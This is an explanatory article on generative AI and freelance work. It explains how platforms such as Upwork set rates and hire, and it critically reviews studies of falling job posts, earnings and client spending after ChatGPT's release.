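# AI and freelance work: faster deadlines, lower rates and the fear of losing jobs

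## How does a freelance market work, and why does AI reach it early?

A freelancer is a self-employed person who sells work to clients by the job or by the hour. Many writers, translators, designers, illustrators and programmers earn their living this way, and others freelance alongside a salaried job. Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT, which create text, code, pictures, sound or video on request, now produce much of what they sell. Freelancers can use AI to work faster, but so can rivals who charge less, and clients can use it instead of hiring a freelancer. Freelance markets react to such changes sooner than most workplaces because of the way clients hire.

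### Counting freelancers

Statistical agencies generally count freelancers among independent contractors. Australia had 1.1 million independent contractors in August 2025, or 7.6% of employed people, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Working arrangements* (2025). That was 33,000 more than a year earlier. In the United States, independent contracting was the sole or main job of 11.9 million people in July 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contingent and Alternative Employment Arrangements Summary* (2024). They made up 7.4% of total employment, up from 6.9% in May 2017. Another 1.9 million Americans did this work as a second job.

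Only some of these people sell work that AI can produce. In Australia, contracting is most common among technicians and trades workers, and the American count includes builders and cleaners. The most relevant American group is arts, design, entertainment, sports and media, where 28.1% of workers were independent contractors, the highest share of any occupation group.

Private counts run far higher. Upwork, which runs one of the largest hiring websites, reported 60 million American freelancers in 2022, about five times the official figure, and *How many gig workers are there* reports at least 42 million Americans in some form of gig work as of 2025. Most of the gap comes from differing definitions and from side work. A salaried translator who takes two commissions a year may well appear in a company's survey, but a government survey that asks about last week will usually miss her. The American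 agency knows about this weakness. *Report on Cognitive Testing for the 2026 Contingent Worker Supplement* (Kaplan, Walker and Narine, 2026) tested new questions on 472 paid volunteers. Of these, 213 had found work through an app or website in the past week, and another 30 had done so in the past four weeks but not in the last one.

### One hire, from posting to rating

An online labour platform is a website, such as Upwork or Fiverr, where clients and freelancers find each other, agree a price and leave ratings. Suppose a shop that sells kitchen equipment wants a 1,500-word buying guide. It posts a description with a budget and a deadline. Freelancers in any country can read the posting and send proposals, each with a price, a short pitch and perhaps samples. The shop then chooses a freelancer after looking through their profiles, which show past jobs, client ratings, a location and a posted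 rate (the hourly price the freelancer advertises).

The shop and the freelancer agree on either a fixed fee, say $200 however long the guide takes, or an hourly rate. If the work goes faster, a freelancer on a fixed fee keeps the saved time, at least until the next negotiation, while a client paying by the hour gets a smaller bill. After delivery the shop pays through the platform and leaves a rating that the next client will see. Fiverr partly reverses the order, since its freelancers advertise packaged services at set prices for clients to buy.

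Freelancers who already have many ratings tend to collect more. *Digital labour and development* (Graham, Hjorth and Lehdonvirta, 2017) describes a Filipino transcriber, Jean, who got most of her work from other freelancers with 500 or more reviews. These freelancers won more jobs than they could do and passed the surplus to her for a small fraction of the fee. They typically wanted the transcript within two to four hours, although the original clients allowed days. Jean was interviewed in 2014 or 2015, so very short deadlines on these platforms are older than ChatGPT.

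### Why buying can stop so quickly

A client who needs less writing can stop posting jobs, whereas an employer has to dismiss a writer or wait for one to leave. Kim-Ly, a Vietnamese data-entry worker in the same study, had left a bank for an online contract at $8 an hour, four times her old salary. The client cut the rate to $6 and then ended the contract without warning, at no cost to itself. She could not find a similar contract and accepted $4 an hour from the next client. A year later she was still earning $4 and did not think she was outstanding enough to ask for more.

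Jobs on freelance platforms are mostly short and on demand. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) argue in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* that this makes them especially sensitive to changes in what clients want. The jobs are also easy to separate from one another. Platforms have encouraged clients to divide work into ever smaller units, a trend that *The health of workers in the global gig economy* describes as the "unbundling of work". A salaried copywriter's product descriptions are tied to meetings, edits and knowledge of the firm, but a client who buys descriptions in batches can give the next batch to a chatbot without changing anything else.

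Language models are good at writing and programming, which are the most common kinds of task on many freelance platforms. Freelancers deliver this work as files, so clients have never needed them to be there in person.

Because freelance contracts are short, any effect of AI should show up in freelance markets before it shows up in payrolls. That effect could be more work or less. Clients can start buying as quickly as they can stop, and cheaper writing might lead some firms to commission more of it.

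Freelancers can also leave a platform quickly, and whether they do affects prices. Liu and colleagues explain that competition for each remaining job stays the same only if freelancers leave as fast as job posts decline. But some freelancers work full time on a platform and are slow to leave, and AI gives everyone a reason to stay, because a job that takes half as long is worth bidding for at a lower price. Say 100 jobs attract 1,000 bids, or ten each. If jobs fall to 70 and bids only to 840, each job draws twelve. Competition did rise in this way on the platform Liu and colleagues studied.

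### Price competition before generative AI

Freelancers were competing on price long before 2022. Graham and colleagues studied records of 61,447 projects completed on one large platform in March 2013, along with interviews with 125 workers in the Philippines, Malaysia, Vietnam, South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria. Most buyers were in rich countries. Sellers were spread much more widely, though workers in India and the Philippines did much of the work. The platform had nine million registered workers and four million clients.

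Workers could see one another's prices and adjusted their own. Nu, a software tester in Vietnam, checked what Filipino freelancers were asking before she set her rate. Tala, a virtual assistant in the Philippines, advertised $8 an hour because her last client had paid that, but she found little work and dropped to $4, then $3.50. Vi, a Vietnamese translator, had researched the market and thought five cents a word was right, but he asked for three when he badly wanted a job.

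These cases were chosen to illustrate a range of experience, so they cannot show how common underbidding was. Several of the workers had also done well. Arvin, who had taught mathematics and computer science at a university in Manila, made almost three times his university salary by writing for American clients. A price that a freelancer in London would call ruinous could be a large pay rise in Manila, which is much of the reason clients could find people to accept it.

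Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany (2021), in *How many online workers are there in the world?*, tried to measure the surplus of sellers across 351 platforms. They estimated that there were 163 million registered profiles, of which about 14 million had ever obtained any work and 3.3 million had completed ten projects or earned $1,000. They took the small size of that last group as a sign of "vast oversupply". The estimates are uncertain because only seven platforms revealed how many of their members had ever worked, and the share ranged from 0.2% to 36.8%. After adjusting for people who use several platforms and accounts that several people share, the estimate of people who had ever worked falls to 9.3 million. Many idle profiles surely belong to people who signed up once and never bid seriously, so the ratio of registered to working profiles exaggerates how many rivals a freelancer faces for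 any one job. Even so, the interviews leave little doubt that sellers outnumbered jobs by enough to push prices down.

This history makes it harder to attribute lower rates to AI. If a translator's rates fell in 2024, some of the drop may be part of a decline that was already under way in 2014.

### Jobs, posted rates, fees and earnings

Studies of freelance work measure different things, which headline writers often confuse. The number of jobs is how many contracts clients offer or freelancers complete. The posted rate is the advertised hourly price, which can differ from what clients actually pay. The fee per job is what the client pays for one finished contract. Total earnings are the number of jobs multiplied by the average fee.

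A hypothetical writer completes ten jobs in a month, five small ones that pay $50 each and five large ones that pay $350 each. The table compares that month with two invented scenarios in which AI changes it.

| | Jobs | Posted rate | Average fee per job | Total earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | $40 an hour | $200 | $2,000 |
| AI speeds up hourly work | 12 | $50 an hour | $150 | $1,800 |
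| Clients do the small jobs with AI | 5 | $40 an hour | $350 | $1,750 |

In the middle row, the writer has raised her rate and won more work, but she earns less because a job that used to take five hours now takes three. In the bottom row, the average fee rises by three quarters, even though no client pays more for any job, because the low-paid jobs have disappeared and only the higher-paid ones are left. The month would look good to someone who saw only the fees.

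Effective hourly pay divides earnings by all hours worked, including unpaid hours spent on proposals. With 20 unpaid hours a month, the writer makes about $29 an hour before AI and about $32 in the middle row, even though her monthly income falls. This is a gain only if she can sell the hours she has saved, and she may not be able to in a market with too many sellers.

### Exposure scores and comparison groups

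To find out whether AI caused a change, researchers first need to know which work it could plausibly affect, so they use exposure scores. For one of the best-known scores, Eloundou and colleagues (2024) went through the tasks that make up each occupation and asked whether a language model could cut the time for each task by at least half with no loss of quality. A task gets full weight if the model alone would save that much time and, in the middle version of their score, half weight if the saving would require extra software built on the model. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, four of the first kind and two of the second, scores (4 + 0.5 × 2) / 10, or 0.5.

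*AI and jobs*, a research review by Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), points out that such scores measure whether automating a task is feasible and leave out the economic, legal and social conditions that decide how likely and how fast it is. A score of 0.5 therefore does not mean that half the jobs will go. The scores also don't show who benefits, because pay can rise in one occupation and fall in another with the same score. Demand for an expert can grow, and her pay with it, if AI takes over the easy part of her work, but her pay can fall if AI lets many more people do the expert part.

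Researchers then compare exposed work with less exposed work, before and after AI arrived, in a method called difference-in-differences. Four numbers are enough to show it. Suppose clients posted 100 writing jobs a month before ChatGPT and 70 after, while jobs in video editing, which a language model can do less about, went from 100 to 90. Writing lost 30 and editing lost 10. The method treats the loss of 10 as what would have happened to writing anyway and credits AI with the rest:

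(70 − 100) − (90 − 100) = −20

Liu and colleagues used this design on a platform's postings, bids and transactions from September 2021 to August 2023. They sorted the jobs into submarkets, used an index by Felten and colleagues to class each submarket as exposed to AI or not, and split the data at ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.

The calculation depends on the parallel-trends assumption that, without ChatGPT, writing would have fallen from 100 to 90, as editing did. Nobody can observe what would have happened without ChatGPT, but researchers can check whether the two kinds of work rose and fell together in the months before its release. If they did, the assumption is more believable, though this doesn't prove it. If firms had also cut their marketing budgets that winter, and had cut writing more than video, the calculation would wrongly attribute the difference to AI.

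The comparison group can also distort the estimate. If AI also removed some of the ten lost editing jobs, the true loss in writing is larger than 20. If writers who have run out of work start bidding for editing jobs, they push editing fees down, and comparing fees then understates the damage to writing. Both problems get worse with time. AI tools for sound and video have been reaching the kinds of work that once made a reasonable baseline, so good comparison groups are scarcer than they were in 2023.

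### What platform records leave out

Platform data are popular with researchers because they record every posting, bid and payment with a date, but they cover only part of freelance work. Many freelancers find clients through former colleagues, repeat business and recommendations, and don't appear in any platform's records. Others start on a platform and move off it. Tran, a Vietnamese software developer whom Graham and colleagues interviewed, met clients in the United States, Canada, India and New Zealand through platforms and later dealt with them directly. Platform records would show such a business as having ended, though Tran was earning $40,000 a year.

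The records of remote platforms also omit work that freelancers must do in person, such as photographing a wedding or interpreting in court. Official surveys of platform work do not fill the gap. The Australian Bureau of Statistics found that 178,500 people had done any digital platform work during 2024–25, compared with 1.1 million independent contractors. The platform workers' most common tasks were delivering food or other goods and driving passengers.

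Freelancers who leave a platform also drop out of its earnings data. If three illustrators earn $500, $2,000 and $3,500 a month and the first closes her account, average earnings among those who remain rise from $2,000 to $2,750. The platform's data don't show whether she found a salaried job, took her clients elsewhere or stopped earning. A fall in job postings is ambiguous too, since clients may have turned to AI, to another platform or to a freelancer they already knew. Workers in the surveys that Kässi and colleagues drew on were active on 1.83 platforms on average, so someone who has a bad year on one site could still have normal earnings overall.

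The freelancers who do appear in the records are probably the easiest to replace, because they sell short, well-specified jobs to strangers who can see a page of cheaper offers. A drop in platform postings is weak evidence about the income of a translator who has had the same six clients for twenty years.

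## Has AI reduced the amount of work freelancers get?

AI has reduced the amount of freelance work on the large platforms, at least in writing and translation. Within months of ChatGPT's release, clients were posting fewer writing jobs relative to jobs that language models were less able to do, and writing was still losing ground in 2026. The studies disagree about programming, and the evidence on graphic design is weaker than it first looked. Most of the careful estimates stop in 2023, when the models were far less capable than they are now, so they cover only the early effects.

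### What freelancers on Upwork lost

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, studied the public work histories of about 79,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT's release, the number of jobs that writers, editors and proofreaders started each month fell by 2%, and their total earnings from those jobs fell by 5.2%, relative to freelancers in occupations that ChatGPT affected less.

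They then ran the same test on the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, which came out in April and July 2022. From April onwards, freelancers who sold design, image editing or art lost 2.1% of their monthly jobs and 5.2% of their earnings. Finding similar losses among other workers at another date makes it less likely that the earlier result was due to something peculiar to the writing market.

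The data cover only five months after ChatGPT's release, and Hui and colleagues later wrote in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* that the losses kept growing during that time. The data also probably leave out some of the freelancers who were hurt most, because the researchers could see only profiles that were still active in April 2023.

A strong record did not protect freelancers, and top earners seem to have lost slightly more. In the INFORMS press release *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025), Hui put the extra loss at 0.5% of jobs and 1.7% of monthly income for every 1% of higher past earnings. That can't be right as stated, because a writer who had earned 10% more than a colleague would then have lost about an extra sixth of her income. The regression uses a roughly logarithmic scale, so a writer who had earned ten times as much as another lost about 1% more of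 her jobs and 4% more of her income, and the income figure is statistically weak. Past earnings made a bigger difference in image work, where Hui and colleagues' 2023 working paper found that freelancers with above-median past earnings lost a further 7% of jobs and 14% of income. Research is mixed on whether skill protects people. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises results from Teutloff and colleagues, who found that novices lost out even in fields where demand for skilled workers rose.

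### What clients stopped posting

In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, published in *Management Science*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) studied the jobs clients posted on a large, unnamed global platform rather than the work freelancers received. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing, software and engineering, which they call automation-prone work, fell by 21% relative to posts for data entry, audio and video work. In the year after image generators arrived, posts for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17% relative to the same group.

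The 2024 working paper by Demirci and colleagues breaks this down by job type, using 1.2 million fixed-price posts from 61 countries between July 2021 and July 2023. The middle column below converts the paper's average logarithms into approximate percentages.

| Job type | Fall in posts after ChatGPT | Fall relative to comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 39% | 30% |
| Software, app and web development | 30% | 21% |
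| Engineering | 21% | 10% |
| Data entry (comparison) | 21% | |
| Video services (comparison) | 7% | |
| Audio services (comparison) | 7% | |

The comparison group as a whole shrank by about 12%. If writing had shrunk at the same rate, 88 of every 100 posts would have remained, but only 61 did, which is about 30% fewer. The total drop of 39% in writing posts therefore reflects both the general slump and a loss specific to writing.

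Demand for data entry fell three times as much as demand for video or audio work. Demirci and colleagues class data entry as manual work, but a chatbot can reformat a list or fill in a spreadsheet, so AI may have taken some of those jobs as well. If writing is compared only with video and audio work, its relative fall is about 34%. Two of the methods the researchers tried rely less on the assumption of parallel trends, and both give a smaller overall fall of about 16%. The comparison also rests on six job types, so the exact figure of 21% is less certain than the finding that demand dropped substantially.

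Liu and colleagues found almost the same drop in demand. Across the 1.6 million jobs they studied, posts in exposed submarkets fell by 22.1% relative to the others, bids fell by 16.8%, and the average job received 13.8% more bids. They read logarithmic coefficients directly as percentages; exact conversion gives falls of about 20% in posts and 15% in bids. The total value of completed work fell further, by 31.5% on the same reading, so either fewer posts led to a hire or clients paid less per hire. Monthly spending in the average exposed submarket was $2,030, and they estimate that it would have been $2,964 without ChatGPT.

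The two studies agree, but they may well have studied the same website. Neither names its platform, but Liu and colleagues counted 2,719 different skill tags on theirs, and Demirci and colleagues counted 2,712 over nearly the same two years. If the website was the same, the teams have checked each other's methods but haven't shown that the loss extends to other platforms.

Liu and colleagues also looked at when posts and bids fell in the exposed submarkets. Posts dropped by about 10% at once and then by about 5% a month. Bids barely moved at first and then fell by 3.6% a month. Competition rose because clients left sooner than freelancers did. The monthly rates probably overstate AI's effect, because this part of the analysis has no comparison group and includes anything else that was shrinking the platform.

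### Why 2% and 21% can both be right

Hui and colleagues averaged over freelancers, while Demirci and colleagues counted job posts in a market, so their results can differ tenfold without contradicting each other. Most people on a freelance platform have no work in any given month. In the Upwork data, only 18% of freelancers started a job in an average month, and mean earnings were $181.

Suppose a platform has 100 writers, and in a normal month 18 of them get one job each. Clients then post three fewer jobs, so 15 writers get one. The market has shrunk by 17%. But 82 writers had no job to lose, and only three in 100 are worse off than before. Hui and colleagues averaged over everyone, including people without work, on a scale where going from one job to none counts as a drop of 0.88. The average change is

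−(3 × 0.88) / 100 = −0.026

which they would report as a fall of 2.6%. A small figure of this kind is compatible with a much larger loss of jobs.

The chance that a writer started any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points. The paper reports this as a drop of about 10% from the baseline, but it is closer to 7% when measured against the 18% of writers who worked in an average month.

Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?*, measured both the total number of jobs and the number per freelancer on one platform. After ChatGPT, the number of professional and business writing jobs that clients filled fell by about 24% relative to jobs in construction design. In the same data, and relative to the same field, the number of writing jobs per established writer fell by less than 8%.

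The studies' different comparison groups add to the gap. Demirci and colleagues compared exposed work with three job types that they thought ChatGPT could hardly affect. Hui and colleagues used a much broader set of occupations, which appears to include programmers. They accept that ChatGPT may have affected this group, so they treat their estimates as a lower bound.

Liu and colleagues' estimate for people who were already earning before ChatGPT comes closer than either of those numbers to describing freelancers who depend on the platform for a living. The value of monthly contracts fell by 20.8% for those who kept working only in exposed submarkets, relative to those who bid only in unexposed ones. For someone with average earnings of $5,916 a year, that is a loss of about $1,230. About 92% of freelancers on the platform came from developing economies, where average income per person was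 about $6,800.

### Programmers: more jobs or more rivals?

Studies disagree most about coding work. Demirci and colleagues found that job posts for software and web work fell by 21% relative to a comparison group. Liu and colleagues found that demand for programming fell about as much as demand for other work exposed to AI. But Qiao and colleagues found that web developers accepted 6.4% more jobs after ChatGPT and earned 66.5% more, while translators lost 9.0% of their jobs and 29.7% of their earnings.

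Qiao and colleagues followed individual freelancers from May to October 2022 and from January to October 2023, leaving out the two months around ChatGPT's release. They matched 3,139 web developers and construction designers on experience, prices and ratings, and did the same for 2,276 translators and construction designers. They chose construction designers for comparison because ChatGPT could do little of their work at the time.

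The 66.5% figure overstates the rise in freelancers' pay. Most freelancers earn nothing in most months, and on a logarithmic scale the step from nothing to a $500 job is enormous, so a modest increase in how often people find work becomes a huge percentage. The same method implies that ChatGPT raised marketing strategists' earnings by 249% and photographers' by 177%, and the figure for photographers is hard to believe.

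Construction design may also have been a poor field to compare others against. Building is unusually sensitive to interest rates, which were rising quickly at the time. If commissions for building plans were falling, almost any other field would appear to gain by comparison, and ten of the thirteen fields in the study did. This would not undermine the finding that translators lost work, since they lost it even relative to a field that may have been shrinking, but it might explain the gain in web development. When Qiao and colleagues allowed each field its own trend over time, the increase in web developers' jobs shrank to about 4% and the fall in translators' jobs to about 6%.

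In their review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues conclude from such results that language work is more at risk of being replaced by AI, while technical work benefits. The evidence from freelance platforms does not support such a clear division, because two of the three studies that measured programming separately found that demand for it fell.

Programmers also faced more competition. Liu and colleagues followed 132,260 freelancers who had bid for work both before and after ChatGPT's release. Many moved towards programming, where the average job paid $345 against $239 elsewhere, and where ChatGPT could now write much of the code for a newcomer. Bids fell by only about 8% in programming, compared with roughly 21% in the other exposed submarkets, although job posts fell by similar amounts in both. New registrations did not account for the difference, so the extra bidders were already on the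 platform.

Freelancers who switched seem to have benefited. Their earnings per bid rose by almost 12%, and their total earnings did not fall significantly. But highly rated freelancers made most of these moves, so a struggling copywriter can't count on the same result from learning to prompt for code. Established programmers faced more competition for a shrinking number of job posts.

### The inflection-point argument

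Qiao and colleagues explain the contrast between translators and web developers with a small economic model. AI lowers freelancers' costs of producing work, but it also lets some clients do without them. In the model, the cost saving outweighs the loss of clients until AI reaches a certain level of ability, the inflection point, after which the loss is larger.

Suppose *n* freelancers sell the same service and AI can do a share *a* of the tasks involved. Producing one unit costs each freelancer (1 − *a*)*c*, where *c* is the cost without AI. The market price is *S*(*a*) − *bQ*, where *Q* is the total amount sold, *b* measures how quickly the price falls as more is sold, and *S*(*a*) is the strength of demand, which declines as AI improves. If each freelancer chooses the most profitable amount to sell, given what the others sell, she ends up selling

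*q* = [*S*(*a*) − (1 − *a*)*c*] / [*b*(*n* + 1)]

A small improvement in AI changes the top of this fraction by *S*′(*a*) + *c*, where *c* is the cost saving and *S*′(*a*), a negative number, is the loss of demand. Freelancers sell more as long as the saving is larger than the loss of demand, and their profits rise and fall with the amount they sell.

For example, suppose there are nine freelancers, with *c* = 40, *b* = 1 and *S*(*a*) = 100 − 50*a*². Without AI, each freelancer sells 6 units. Sales per freelancer peak at 6.8 units when AI can do 40% of the tasks, then fall back to 6 at 80% and to 5 at 100%.

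This account could explain how the same tool helps web developers and hurts translators, and it suggests that freelancers who are gaining now could lose later. But the result depends on two assumptions. The first is that demand falls faster and faster as AI improves, which the paper supports with plausible arguments about word of mouth and specialised software but does not measure. The second is that the number of freelancers stays the same. If AI makes the work easy enough to attract two more people, each of the eleven sells only 5.7 units at what was the peak, less than before AI existed. Liu and colleagues observed this kind of movement into programming.

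Qiao and colleagues used the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 to test the idea. Under the theory, once AI has passed the inflection point in a field, further improvement should never help freelancers there. Consistent with this, no loss after ChatGPT turned into a gain after GPT-4 in any of the thirteen fields. In four fields, including information security and financial planning, a gain after ChatGPT was followed by a decline after GPT-4. The researchers interpret this as those fields passing the inflection point, but none of the four declines in jobs is significant at the 5% level. The results are compatible with the theory but are only a weak test of it, and the theory cannot predict when a given occupation will pass the inflection point.

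### Interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom

When ChatGPT was released, many firms were cutting back on office work after hiring heavily during the pandemic, and the US Federal Reserve had been raising interest rates since March 2022. Either could have shrunk clients' budgets even without ChatGPT.

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, make the best case for this explanation. They used American unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate how likely workers in each occupation group were to be claiming benefits. In occupations exposed to AI, this likelihood began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and levelled off afterwards. The apparent effect of ChatGPT was large when they left interest rates out, but they found no significant additional change after its release once they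 allowed the effect of exposure to vary with the interest rate. Studies that treat November 2022 as the turning point and ignore interest rates could therefore wrongly attribute the change to AI.

Their data cover employees, and freelancers generally can't claim unemployment insurance. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites Humlum and Vestergaard's finding that AI adoption was not the main cause of falling employment among young workers in Denmark, but the Danish data also cover employees. Freelancers could have lost short writing jobs to AI well before any employee lost a job to it. Still, the main estimates in the four freelance studies don't include a term for interest rates, so the objection needs an answer.

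There is fairly good evidence that rising interest rates don't explain the fall in writing jobs. Rates could distort the comparison only if they hurt writing more than data entry or video, in which case writing should have started to fall behind during 2022. Demirci and colleagues found that posts for jobs exposed to AI and posts for the comparison jobs moved roughly together from July 2021 until ChatGPT's release, including through eight months of rising rates, and separated afterwards. Liu and colleagues repeated their analysis as if ChatGPT had been released a year earlier and found no effect, so an ordinary winter dip doesn't explain the fall either.

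Demirci and colleagues also measured how often people searched Google for ChatGPT together with each type of work. Job posts fell by about 8% for each standard deviation of additional searches. Interest rates would not obviously explain why posts fell more in the types of work with more searches, though with so few types the pattern could partly be luck.

The answer is less convincing for software. Technology firms and start-ups buy a lot of freelance programming. Many had expanded during the pandemic, and higher borrowing costs could have reduced their freelance budgets some months later. Frank and colleagues point to a steep fall in job advertisements for employed software developers over 2022 and 2023. Some of the fall in freelance programming probably has the same cause.

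The evidence on images is the most open to doubt. Image generators came out between April and September 2022, while interest rates were rising, so timing can't separate the effects of the two. Demirci and colleagues found a fall of about 13% using only data from before ChatGPT's release, but one of their four methods showed no significant change in that period. Liu and colleagues found no effect from image tools.

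Demirci and colleagues dropped social media marketing, search engine optimisation and statistical analysis from their main comparison because demand for them had already been moving differently from demand for other work. They report that this made little difference. They also left out translation, because tools such as Google Translate had already been affecting it. Qiao and colleagues estimate a 9% loss for translators, but their data begin only six months before the break, which is too short a period to reveal a slow decline that started years earlier. Part of the 9% may be due to such a decline.

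Together, the comparisons make it likely that ChatGPT caused a good part of the fall in writing jobs. The evidence is weaker for programming and weaker still for images.

### Estimates that run into 2026

Few comparable studies have later data. The most recent figures on job posts come from *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, by Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026). The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both have a commercial interest in the subject, but they can also see records that outsiders cannot. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, content-writing posts on Upwork fell at more than twice the rate of posts overall. Over the following year, content writing's share of all posts fell by nearly a third, from 1.84% to 1.27%.

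Chin and colleagues compared 63 categories of work on Upwork with a sample of ChatGPT conversations. They calculated how common each activity was in ChatGPT in late 2025 relative to its share of Upwork posts in early 2023. The results for 43 categories fit substitution, because work people often do with ChatGPT lost share on Upwork or work they seldom do with it gained share. In six categories, people used ChatGPT heavily and the work gained share. The other 14 lost share although people used ChatGPT relatively little for them.

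These figures are relevant to the earlier studies, but they are descriptive and have no comparison group, and a category's share can change because other categories grow. Data entry and transcription fell from 1.39% of posts to 1.09% in the year to mid-2026, so data entry would make a poor baseline today. Web development's share fell by 2.0 percentage points while mobile development's rose by 2.3, which gives little support to the idea of a lasting boom for web developers but doesn't suggest a collapse in programming work either. Graphic design's share hardly changed.

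Upwork contract records through March 2026 also suggest that the loss has grown, from a 7.0% fall in contracts to a 9.6% fall by 2025–26. That is a slower decline than people might have expected from the first months after ChatGPT, given how much the models have improved.

None of these records include the client's reason for not hiring, so researchers need evidence from clients to learn why, such as the company spending data in *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026).

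## Are clients replacing freelancers with AI?

Some clients are probably replacing freelancers with AI, but nobody has measured how much work has moved. Companies that used freelance platforms in 2022 have since cut the share of their spending that goes to those platforms, and they now spend far more on AI. Yet while they were cutting back, AI could complete very few freelance projects from start to finish to a professional standard. Clients seem to stop hiring freelancers well before AI can do everything those freelancers did.

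### What companies pay platforms and AI firms

The most direct evidence comes from Ramp, a company that sells corporate cards and bill-payment software. *Payrolls to Prompts*, by Ryan Stevens, Ramp's director of applied sciences, uses customers' payment records from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025. The records cover card payments and bank transfers, which make up 66% of the spending, so he could see most of what each firm paid to each supplier.

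He counted payments to seven platforms (Upwork, Fiverr, Toptal, PeoplePerHour, Arc, MarketerHire and Catalant) and to two AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. He included only firms that were already spending steadily through Ramp in 2021 and had paid a platform in each of the first two quarters of 2022.

The platforms' share of total spending fell from 0.66% in the last quarter of 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from 0% to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that paid a platform in the second quarter of 2022 paid none in the second quarter of 2025.

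Even if every dollar that left the platforms had gone to OpenAI or Anthropic, it would account for less than a fifth of the rise in AI's share, so most of the money spent on AI must have come from somewhere else.

Platforms' share of spending can also fall while the amount clients pay them holds steady or grows. The total that Ramp's customers paid to platforms began to shrink steadily only around the third quarter of 2024, so the earlier fall in share probably came largely from growth in other spending. Job posts on the big platforms, however, had dropped within months of ChatGPT's release. Either Ramp's customers reacted later than other clients, or they were growing fast enough to hide the effect.

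### Three cents of AI for each dollar cut

Stevens then tested whether the firms that depended most on platforms changed their spending most. He sorted firms into four equal groups by the share of their spending that went to platforms in the second quarter of 2022. In simplified form, his regression is

*s*ᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + δₜ*E*ᵢ + εᵢₜ

Here *s*ᵢₜ is the share of firm *i*'s spending in quarter *t* that goes to platforms, αᵢ is the firm's usual level, and γₜ is the effect of anything that changed for all firms in that quarter, such as a recession or general enthusiasm for AI. *E*ᵢ is the firm's group, and εᵢₜ is the variation the model doesn't explain. The main number of interest is δₜ, the change since the first half of 2022 in the gap between the heavier users of platforms and the lightest users. Stevens also ran the regression with AI's share of spending in place of the platforms' share.

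By the third quarter of 2025, the platforms' share of spending had fallen 15 percentage points more among the firms that used them most than among those that used them least, and AI's share had risen 0.8 points more. In the second-heaviest group of users, the platforms' share had fallen 2 points. Stevens describes the top group as firms with at least 75% of their spending on platforms, but he divided the firms into quartiles, so he probably means the 75th percentile.

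Stevens divided the change in AI spending by the change in freelance platform spending. For each dollar the heaviest users cut from platforms, they spent $0.03 more on OpenAI and Anthropic. The next group spent $0.30 more. Stevens thinks the true figure lies between the two, and he infers from the $0.03 figure that AI makes the work 20 to 25 times cheaper.

These numbers don't quite match. Dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about $0.05, which implies a 19-fold saving, while $0.03 implies a 33-fold saving. Rounding may explain some of the difference. The $0.30 figure is also uncertain because the results for that group are statistically significant only in the final quarter.

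Even an exact ratio would show the price of replacing a freelancer only if the AI did the freelancer's work. Suppose a firm ends a $10,000 video contract because its product launch is over, and in the same quarter buys $300 of ChatGPT subscriptions to help its staff with email. The ratio is $0.03 of AI spending for each dollar cut from freelancing, even though AI has replaced nobody. The shares of a budget also have to add up to 100%, so if platforms lost 15 points and the two AI companies gained 0.8, the other 14 or so points went elsewhere. Some of that money may have paid for employees, agencies or other AI products that took over the work, and some surely had nothing to do with freelancing.

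### Would these firms have cut back anyway?

Some of the fall results from how Stevens chose and sorted the firms. For example, two firms might both hire freelancers for occasional six-month projects and have a project running half the time. Each spends 20% of its budget on platforms during a project and 2% between projects. If only the first has a project running in early 2022, it is classed as a heavy user and the second as a light one. Over the following years both average 11%, a fall of 9 points for the first and a rise of 9 for the second. The regression would show platform spending falling by 18 points more at the heavy user, although neither firm had changed its habits or bought any AI.

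The same caution applies to the firms that stopped hiring on platforms altogether. Every firm in the sample was hiring on a platform in early 2022, and firms that started later are left out, so the number of active clients was almost certain to fall. A company that hires freelancers in half of all quarters would have a one-in-two chance of showing no spending in the second quarter of 2025. Knowing how many firms that used platforms in 2018 had stopped by 2021 would help show whether the observed rate is unusual, but Stevens's records don't go back that far.

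Growth can similarly make a firm seem to be cutting back on freelancers. A start-up that pays a designer $3,000 out of a quarterly budget of $15,000 spends 20% of it on platforms. If its quarterly budget grows to $100,000 three years later, the same fee is only 3%. The firms that spent the largest shares on freelancers in 2022 were presumably small, and the regression includes only those still spending in 2025, which are more likely to have grown.

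Another problem is that the heaviest users were spending significantly more on platforms in the last quarter of 2021 than in the first half of 2022, which suggests that they were already cutting back a year before ChatGPT came out. Stevens acknowledges the problem and points out that the later drop was much larger and lasted. The higher spending in 2021 also counts a little against the first explanation, because users who had simply been caught in the middle of a big project should have been spending less beforehand.

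His measure of AI spending leaves out Google, Microsoft and Meta because he could not separate their AI products from everything else they sell. It also leaves out servers and the engineers hired to set up AI systems, because he had no data on those costs. The true cost of replacing a dollar of freelance work is therefore probably higher than $0.03. His measure of freelance spending also misses payments to freelancers whom firms found on a platform and now pay directly.

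Ramp sells software for controlling company spending, so a finding of 20-fold savings is good for its business. Its customers are probably younger and keener on technology than the average client. But payment records are more reliable than managers' survey answers about their use of AI.

Two of Stevens's findings are harder to explain by sorting or growth. The larger the share of its budget a firm spent on freelance platforms before ChatGPT, the more it later spent on AI, and the relationship was nearly linear. The heavier users also started buying AI sooner. Small technology firms might buy a lot of both, but the pattern is what one would expect if firms were trying AI on work they used to send to freelancers. This makes some replacement likely, but gives little idea of how much there was.

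### What AI can finish on its own

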